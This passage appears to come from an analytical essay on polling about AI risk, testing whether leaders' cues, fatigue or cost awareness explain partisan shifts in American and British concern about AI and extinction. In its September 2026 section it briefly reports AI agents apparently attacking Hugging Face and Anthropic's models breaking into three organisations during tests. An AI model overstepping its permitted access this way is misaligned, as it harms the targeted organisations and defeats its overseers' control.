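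Party switching could explain a shift of about 10 points in each party only if a tenth of each party switched, with everyone who left the Republicans concerned about AI and everyone who joined them unconcerned. Real switchers would be more mixed. If 70% of those who left the Republicans were concerned and 40% of those who joined were, replacing 1% of the party would lower the share of Republicans who are concerned by only 0.3 points, so a third of the party would have to change. About 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, so few can have switched because of it. People who switched for other reasons may have contributed a point or two, for instance if young men who like new technology joined the Republicans in 2024.

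Politico's poll avoids part of this problem by grouping people by their 2024 vote, which stays the same if they later switch parties, although they may misremember it. Harris voters were still 14 points more likely than Trump voters to want a pause. This shows that party switching since the election did not create the gap, but without an earlier poll that grouped people the same way, it doesn't show whether the gap has grown.

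### Jobs and data centers

Democrats may have become more worried about AI because they expect it to take jobs from people like them. The share of Democrats who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, a larger increase than in their general concern about AI. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

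Democrats tend to work where AI is spreading. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup's surveys of workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant once the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they compared people in the same occupations and industries, so it reflects people's jobs more than their politics. Fortune (2026) reports that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that the counties most exposed to AI lean Democratic because they have more office work.

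But Democrats held those jobs in 2023 too, when they were the less worried party. Exposure can explain the change only if AI began to look more threatening to office workers. That is possible, since AI became much better at writing and programming. But in the Institute for Family Studies' survey, described below, college-educated voters were much less worried than others that AI would take their own job within two years. Republicans' expectations about jobs barely changed, so those expectations cannot explain the 10-point fall in Republicans' concern.

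Data centers are a weaker explanation for the split, because both parties dislike them. In the Associated Press poll, about 60% of people supported limits on new ones, regardless of party. Concern about AI's effect on the environment is more partisan, and the share of Democrats who were concerned rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. In Brodeur's experiment, reading about environmental harms made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so this concern may have added to Democrats' fears.

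### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

People may also decide for themselves who will gain and lose from AI, then support politicians who agree with them. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three co-authors measured such beliefs among 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint of an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. YouGov carried out the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). Respondents said what they thought AI would do to wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would replace workers or help them.

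The researchers used latent class analysis, a method that looks for answers that tend to go together and infers hidden types of people from them. Suppose that two types are equally common. One has a 90% chance of saying that AI will replace workers and an 80% chance of saying that it will lower wages. For the other, the chances are 20% and 10%. The probability that someone who gives both answers belongs to the pessimistic type is

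(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

The analysis estimated the size of each type of respondent and its typical answers at the same time. It found four types: Substituters, who expected AI to replace workers; Complementers, who expected it to make workers more capable; Skeptics, who doubted that it would have the effects people predict; and Uncertains. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration.

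In 2023, the partisan split on these beliefs was the reverse of what Pew later found. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reported that Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. It described Democrats as generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers. By June 2026, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs.

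If people had chosen their party to match firm beliefs about AI, the party with more Substituters should have stayed more pessimistic. The reversal suggests that people held their beliefs about winners and losers loosely enough to change them with politics or events. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) attributes the partisan pattern to voters adopting their leaders' views, but a survey taken at one time cannot show who influenced whom. Magistro and two colleagues have since received a grant to track these beliefs for two years, which may show whether people change them before or after they change their politics.

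### Republicans who disagree with their leaders

The White House has not persuaded all Republican voters to share its position on AI. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about AI policy for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Each respondent read about a Republican or Democratic candidate who took one of three positions, with party and position chosen at random, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. One position was support for limiting states' power to regulate AI. Republican leaders in Congress had twice tried to pass such limits, and Trump had then pursued them by executive order.

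In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who took this position lost support among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. They did not lose support this way in other states, and Republican-leaning voters in the most Democratic states favoured them for it. This does not fit well with a simple account in which supporters copy their leader, since one would expect Trump's voters to be most loyal in his strongest states.

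The experiment's results warrant caution. The institute campaigns against limiting the states' power, although Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible. Voters in a Republican state may also object to the federal government overruling their own legislature, whatever they think of AI. The experiment also left out Trump's position, so those who punished the candidate may not have known they were disagreeing with the president.

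The survey also tested arguments without naming who made them. Among all voters, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, while 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. Pro-acceleration rhetoric therefore seems to persuade few people by its content alone, and would need to come from someone trusted to persuade more.

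Politico's poll is closer to the subject of catastrophe. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted to pause AI development to reduce its risks and 40% wanted it to continue. Trump had publicly rejected limits on AI by 14 September, the second of the poll's three days, so some of his voters may have supported a pause before they knew he opposed one.

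## Whether the signals changed before opinion did

Voters may hold an opinion before they hear their leader's, so a test of the elite-cue claim has to check the order of events. If the claim is right, the signals should change first and concern should then move in the same direction. Three periods allow at least a rough check: the warnings of 2023, the White House's turn toward accelerating AI development in early 2025, and the dispute between executives and the president in September 2026.

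### The warnings of 2023

YouGov recorded its highest level of American concern about AI causing human extinction, 46%, on 3 April 2023. That was 12 days after the date on the pause letter and eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement. YouGov had not asked this question before the letter, so nobody can tell whether the letter raised concern, whether ChatGPT had already raised it, or whether as many people would have said they were concerned years earlier.

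The months after April are more informative. Altman's testimony, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park declaration all followed, yet by 20 November concern was at 43%. Concern may have risen in June and faded by November, as climate concern did after bursts of publicity. But Rethink Priorities ran the surveys closest to the statement and found almost no change in everyday worry about AI.

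British opinion seems to fit the claim better, but only in part. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then to 17% about 15 months later, in a survey published shortly after the statement. No other cause's share rose. Support for government contingency plans against AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%. Britons had changed their minds about which dangers were likely, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten.

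Those 15 months included the release of ChatGPT and both warnings, and the rise could have followed any of them. Answers to another British question narrow the timing. In May 2023, 17% said their first thought about AI concerned the risk to humanity's survival. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November, the figure was 18%, and YouGov reported that attitudes on every question in that survey had remained constant for six months. The statement, the prime minister's response to it and the preparations for a summit in Britain had produced no lasting change in those answers.

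Most of the British rise therefore probably happened before the end of May, while people were getting used to ChatGPT and the pause letter was in the news. But this is an inference from two different questions, and someone could newly count AI among the three most likely causes of extinction and still, like about half of Britons, think first of jobs.

### Before and after Vance's speech

YouGov surveyed Americans before and after Trump's return to office and Vance's speech in Paris. It found 36% concerned about extinction between 27 November and 3 December 2024, and 37% between 5 and 7 March 2025, about three weeks after the speech. YouGov describes the respondents to the earlier survey as adult citizens, the same population as in March, so the results are comparable. The 1-point rise has a corrected margin of error of 5.4 points.

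The speech could have had a small effect within that margin. Based on the earlier estimate of its reach, it might have reassured at most 7% of adults. If 36% of those people had been worried beforehand, national concern would have dropped by about 2.5 points, too little for surveys of this size to detect. The surveys therefore can't rule out that Vance persuaded some people, but they do show that the 10-point fall came before his speech.

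Opinion on AI's wider effects moved against the administration's message. YouGov found that the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025. Vance had also argued for lighter regulation, but support for much more regulation of AI rose from 41% of Americans in March 2025 to 48% a year later (YouGov, 2026), a 7-point increase with a corrected margin of error of about 5.5 points. Feelings about AI hardly changed over the same year. In both surveys, 47% said they were concerned about advances in AI, and the share who were scared rose from 22% to 23%.

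If Republicans took their cue from Vance, the effect should be clearest in their answers. YouGov (2025) broke down the extinction question by party in March:

| Concern about extinction, March 2025 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned | 38% | 38% | 35% |
| Not very concerned | 32% | 23% | 26% |
| Not at all concerned | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Not sure | 15% | 19% | 10% |

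Concern was 3 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, with a corrected margin of error of about 10 points. WIOD reports that in August 2023, on a different question, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats told YouGov that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero.

Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be "not at all concerned", though, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Reassurance might well work this way, making mild sceptics certain before it calms anyone who is worried. Breaking down the late-2024 survey by party would show whether as many Republicans already felt this way before Vance spoke.

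The administration does not seem to have persuaded Republicans to stop thinking of AI as a possible cause of extinction. In August 2025, three weeks after the AI Action Plan, YouGov (2025) asked Americans the British question about the most likely causes, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. Republicans were not necessarily more afraid of AI, because respondents had three choices and 56% of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other causes.

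### Whether the signals of 2024 explain the fall

A defender of the elite-cue claim can argue that the cue came a year earlier. During 2024 most warnings came from less powerful people, while company leaders talked more about the benefits of AI. Carl, the hypothetical respondent who forgot the warnings, would have become less concerned that year without anyone telling him that AI was safe. On this account, elites caused the fall in concern when they stopped warning, before Vance could have influenced it.

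That fits the fall between November 2023 and late 2024. The same account also has to fit the other intervals between YouGov's surveys.

| Interval | Main signals | Change expected from cues | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | Warnings from executives and governments | Rise, or no change | −3 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | Fewer senior warnings, more talk of benefits | Fall | −7 |
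| Late 2024 to March 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order, Vance speaks in Paris | Fall | +1 |
| March to June 2025 | Altman argues against slowing down | Fall, or no change | +6 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | Action plan, but warnings from Hawley, Bannon, Sanders and Amodei | Unclear | +2 |

Concern clearly moved in the same direction as the cues only in the second interval. The first and third changes are small enough to be chance, so they would be compatible with weak cues, but the rise in the spring of 2025 was in the opposite direction. The fit is worse if opinion takes one interval to respond, because the warnings of 2023 would then have lowered concern in 2024, and the White House's shift toward speed would have raised it in 2025.

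The table isn't a strict test. The rise in the fourth interval is barely outside its margin of error, and nobody has counted the signals. Anyone who already knows that concern fell can also easily pick signals from 2024 that fit. The AI employees' open letter, Trump's remark about the danger of AI and California's vetoed safety bill came in the same year. If YouGov had found a rise in concern, these events would have explained it equally well.

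Fatigue with the warnings would also have lowered concern in 2024, and it better explains why the share of unconcerned people was already growing in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. Whichever account is right, the change in concern was specific to extinction. The share of employed Americans who worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024 and 34% in August 2024.

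### September 2026

The signals conflicted in September 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace on the 12th, and Trump had rejected any limit by the 14th. Earlier that month, Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, according to The Blaze. If people follow leaders of their own party, Democrats should have become more worried after these events, while Republicans should have become less worried or at least held steady. But Republicans also had a reason to become more worried, because Bannon appeared with Sanders at a Washington forum on the dangers of AI on 15 September, according to Common Dreams.

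Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the following two weeks, but few had put the same question to Americans shortly before.

| Earlier reading | Later reading | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives concerned about extinction (YouGov) | September 2026: 61% and 44% (YouGov) | Three years apart |
| 2025: about half of Democrats highly concerned about AI and the environment (Associated Press) | September 2026: about two-thirds (Associated Press) | Does not measure fear of catastrophe |
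| 29 May–1 June 2026: 65% say AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | Autumn 2026: 64% say it is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | Different pollsters and wording |

The first two comparisons use the same question but can't isolate any change in opinion during September. The 19-point rise YouGov reported among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years.

The third comparison is closer in time. In the late May survey, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story on the later survey, gives the shares as about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to roughly 25, while the national figure stayed almost the same. One would expect this change if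 Trump's refusal had persuaded some Republicans and the executives' warnings had persuaded some Democrats.

Differences between the two polls explain part of this, but probably not all. About 12% of YouGov's respondents gave none of the three substantive answers, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's. Among those who chose one, 74% said "too fast" in the YouGov poll and 65% in the AP-NORC poll. If this gap reflects a general difference between the polls, it should have lowered the Democratic figure too.

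Pollsters also define partisans differently. Suppose a third of AP-NORC's Republicans were people who only lean towards the party, and that they answered as YouGov's independents did, with 59% saying "too quickly". The expected Republican figure would then be

(2/3) × 66 + (1/3) × 59 = 64

which is still well above a half. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that Republicans followed Trump, provided most of the later interviews took place after he had spoken. It would be much stronger if one organisation had done both surveys. The wording also concerns the pace of development, on which Trump had given a clear cue, and a Republican may accept his view of the pace without becoming less afraid of extinction.

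Events also make the timing harder to interpret. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack, which OpenAI found its own agents had probably carried out. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Such incidents could have both frightened people directly and prompted the executives to call for a slower pace. Concern would then rise soon after the executives spoke even if their statements had no effect on it.

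Opinion of AI was also worsening before the summer. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives and on education. Comparing only two polls, one from the spring and one from late September, could not separate that earlier trend from the effects of the incidents, the warnings and Trump's reply.

The incidents can't so easily explain why the parties diverged, since Republicans and Democrats heard about the same attacks. They could explain it in part if Democrats trusted Trump's government less to deal with the attacks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offers a better starting point for separating these causes, because it asked the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, and reported the results by party. Repeating those questions in a third survey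 would show how each party's views had changed since just before or during the first disclosures.

### Britain as a comparison

Britons heard the same executives as Americans did but had different party leaders. Concern should move similarly in both countries if executives drive it, but the American pattern after January 2025 should differ from the British one if party leaders do.

The British evidence comes from several questions. *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, on the Greek news site tothemaonline, reports King's College London figures on whether people think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

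| British question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | 7% in February 2022 | 17% around June 2023 |
| First thought about AI is the risk to humanity's survival (YouGov) | 17% in May 2023 | 18% in autumn 2023 |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits (King's College London) | 48% in October 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |

Between late 2023 and June 2026, British opinion became slightly more negative, while Pew's measure of American concern was 52% at both the start and the end. Neither country's total shows any lasting calming effect from the rhetoric of 2025. But opposite movements among Republicans and Democrats offset each other in the American total, and the British total could include similar offsetting movements.

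YouGov's British polls from 2026 cannot be used to extend its series on extinction. In September, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, whose headline is about AI's impact in general. In a separate survey of 1,287 UK adults, YouGov found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. That figure is not comparable with the 17% from 2023 because the two questions measure different things, as their American versions do.

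There is more direct evidence that the September warnings reached people in Britain. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Priya Minhas of Opinium thinks the conversation is "cutting through". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was meanwhile promising international cooperation on AI, so Britons, unlike Americans under Trump, did not hear their own leader dismiss the subject.

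People are poor judges of why they changed their behaviour, though. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, published in July 2026, reported that 42% were already limiting their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. Some of them may have told Opinium two months later that they were doing so because of the warnings.

British voters, who don't have Trump as a leader, also differ by party on AI policy. In May 2026, YouGov found that 55% to 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green supported a tax on work done by AI, compared with 38% of Conservatives and 34% of Reform UK voters. Attitudes to taxes and business probably explain much of this gap and may explain some of the American one. Voters for the two main parties agreed on a different question in 2023, when only 17% of Conservatives and 13% of Labour voters were confident that governments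 could regulate AI effectively.

Britain is an imperfect control because British news covers American presidents closely. A speech by Vance or Trump can reach British voters as well as American ones.

### What each explanation predicts

Cue-taking, fatigue and awareness of the costs of precaution could all lower concern, but they imply different timing and different patterns between the parties.

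| Explanation | When concern should move | How the parties should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-taking | After leaders change what they say, in the direction of the change | They separate when their leaders disagree |
| Fatigue | Down gradually after the warnings peak, with less response to each new one | Hardly at all |
| Awareness of costs | Down as people learn what slowing AI would cost | Larger fall among people who care most about growth and competition with China |

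The data provide the most evidence on the timing of cue-taking, which is consistent with the 2024 fall but not with the spring of 2025. They also provide some evidence on party differences. Pew's surveys show the parties diverging on everyday AI, and concern about extinction rose among liberals while staying level among conservatives.

The 2024 decline in concern also came when fatigue predicts it should. Fatigue can't explain the later recovery, unless the summer's incidents or some earlier event renewed people's interest. Its prediction about party is untested for extinction, because testing it requires comparing Republicans' and Democrats' answers to YouGov's question in 2023 and late 2024. If concern fell by about 10 points in both parties, fatigue or a shared loss of news coverage would be the better explanation. A decline only among Republicans would favour cue-taking or awareness of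 costs.

Awareness of the drawbacks of slowing AI is the least tested of the three. To learn whether it changed before opinion did, a pollster would have to ask people repeatedly what drawbacks they expect and how worried they are. The polls of September 2026 suggest that people can recognize these drawbacks and still fear AI. CBS News found that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China, and most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

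The explanations based on costs and cue-taking predict party differences that are hard to tell apart. In the AP-NORC survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with China highly important aims of AI policy. A Republican who worried less about AI in 2025 may have followed Trump, or may have reached the same view independently by thinking about China. Trump's speeches may also have led her to think about China, in which case the two explanations describe the same process.

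### Politicians who follow voters

Leaders read polls, so public opinion can change first and prompt the signal. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the 2023 statement by saying that people would be concerned and that he wanted them "to be reassured". His words were a cue, but he chose them because he expected people to be worried.

Widely spaced polls can make this order look reversed. Suppose voters become worried in February, a senator sees it in private polling in March and gives a speech in May, and the next public poll appears in June. In the public polls, the rise in concern would appear to follow the speech. More than a year separates YouGov's readings of November 2023 and late 2024, which is long enough for this mistake to occur.

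The Democrats are the most likely case of leaders following voters on AI. In Pew's surveys, Democratic voters' concern about AI in everyday life was already rising by June 2025, before Sanders took up the subject and before Democratic candidates made the industry a target. Backlash against Trump, who had taken office that January, would also explain why voters seem to have become more concerned before most of their leaders did, but cues from those leaders would not. The leaders could still have added to the concern once they joined in.

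Trump does not fit this pattern. When he refused to slow AI down, his own 2024 voters leaned slightly towards a pause, and most adults disapproved of his handling of AI. He may have been responding to donors or to fear of China, but he wasn't copying public opinion. His refusal is therefore a better test of cue-taking than the Democratic campaign, because if Republicans later move towards his position, it will be harder to argue that he was following them.

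Executives are harder to judge because a company facing a hostile public might call for caution to protect its reputation. The same incidents could also have caused both the public's mood and the executives' statements. The order of events in September 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A study that could settle the order

A decisive study would interview the same people before and after a leader reversed position, as Slothuus and Bisgaard did in Denmark. Because researchers can't control when a reversal happens, they would have to start early and ask YouGov's extinction question every two months. They would need at least two interviews before the reversal to see whether opinion was already changing. They would also record each person's party, trust in the leader and beliefs about the downsides of slowing AI.

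Within days of the reversal, a survey would ask respondents which of several statements the leader had made recently, including one invented statement to catch people who guess. This would separate those who had heard the news from those who had not. But the two groups also differ in other ways, since people who hear about a speech also hear about hacking incidents. Comparing the two parties helps with this. Suppose, as an invented example, that Trump changes his mind and calls for a slowdown.

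| Change in share concerned | Heard the reversal | Did not hear it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +9 | +2 | 7 points |
| Democrats | +4 | +1 | 3 points |

Other news that attentive people heard would account for the 3-point difference among Democrats. Subtracting those 3 points from the 7-point difference among Republicans leaves 4 points for the effect of hearing their own leader. This assumes that the other news affects both parties equally and that Democrats neither follow Trump nor react against him. If Democrats do react against him, their concern rises less than the other news alone would raise it, and the 4-point estimate is too high.

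The experiment proposed earlier could check that assumption on a separate sample by showing people Trump's actual words, with his name attached at random. If seeing his name made Democrats less concerned, researchers could measure that backlash and correct the panel's estimate for it. The experiment would also show whether Republicans respond to the argument or to Trump himself. If the argument worked equally well on them without his name, that would support awareness of costs, or simple persuasion, over party loyalty.

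The panel would have to be large. If p is the share concerned and r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after, the variance of one person's change is about

v = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

With p at 0.45 and r at 0.6, v is 0.198. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect d, each of the four groups in the table needs

n = 4v × (2.8 / d)²

people. An effect of 4 points requires about 3,900 in each group, or 15,500 in all. An effect of 7 points requires about 5,100 in all. Surveying new people each time would remove the benefit of the correlation and need two and a half times as many. Unequal groups would also raise the number, and few people may hear about any one speech.

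The results would distinguish between most of the rival explanations. If politicians follow voters, the concern measured in the interviews should start to change before the leader's reversal. If people are tiring of the issue, concern should fall steadily whether or not they heard the leader. The cue-taking explanation requires concern to hold steady before the reversal and then change mainly among the leader's supporters who heard him. It also requires his name to have a matching effect in the experiment.

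A cheaper study could begin with the 20,810 people YouGov surveyed on 3 April 2023. Reinterviewing those still on its panel would show who had changed their minds and whether they had also changed party. The study would miss the low point of late 2024 unless some of them were also surveyed then. It also could not show what they had heard in the meantime, which only a panel already running when a leader next changes position can measure.
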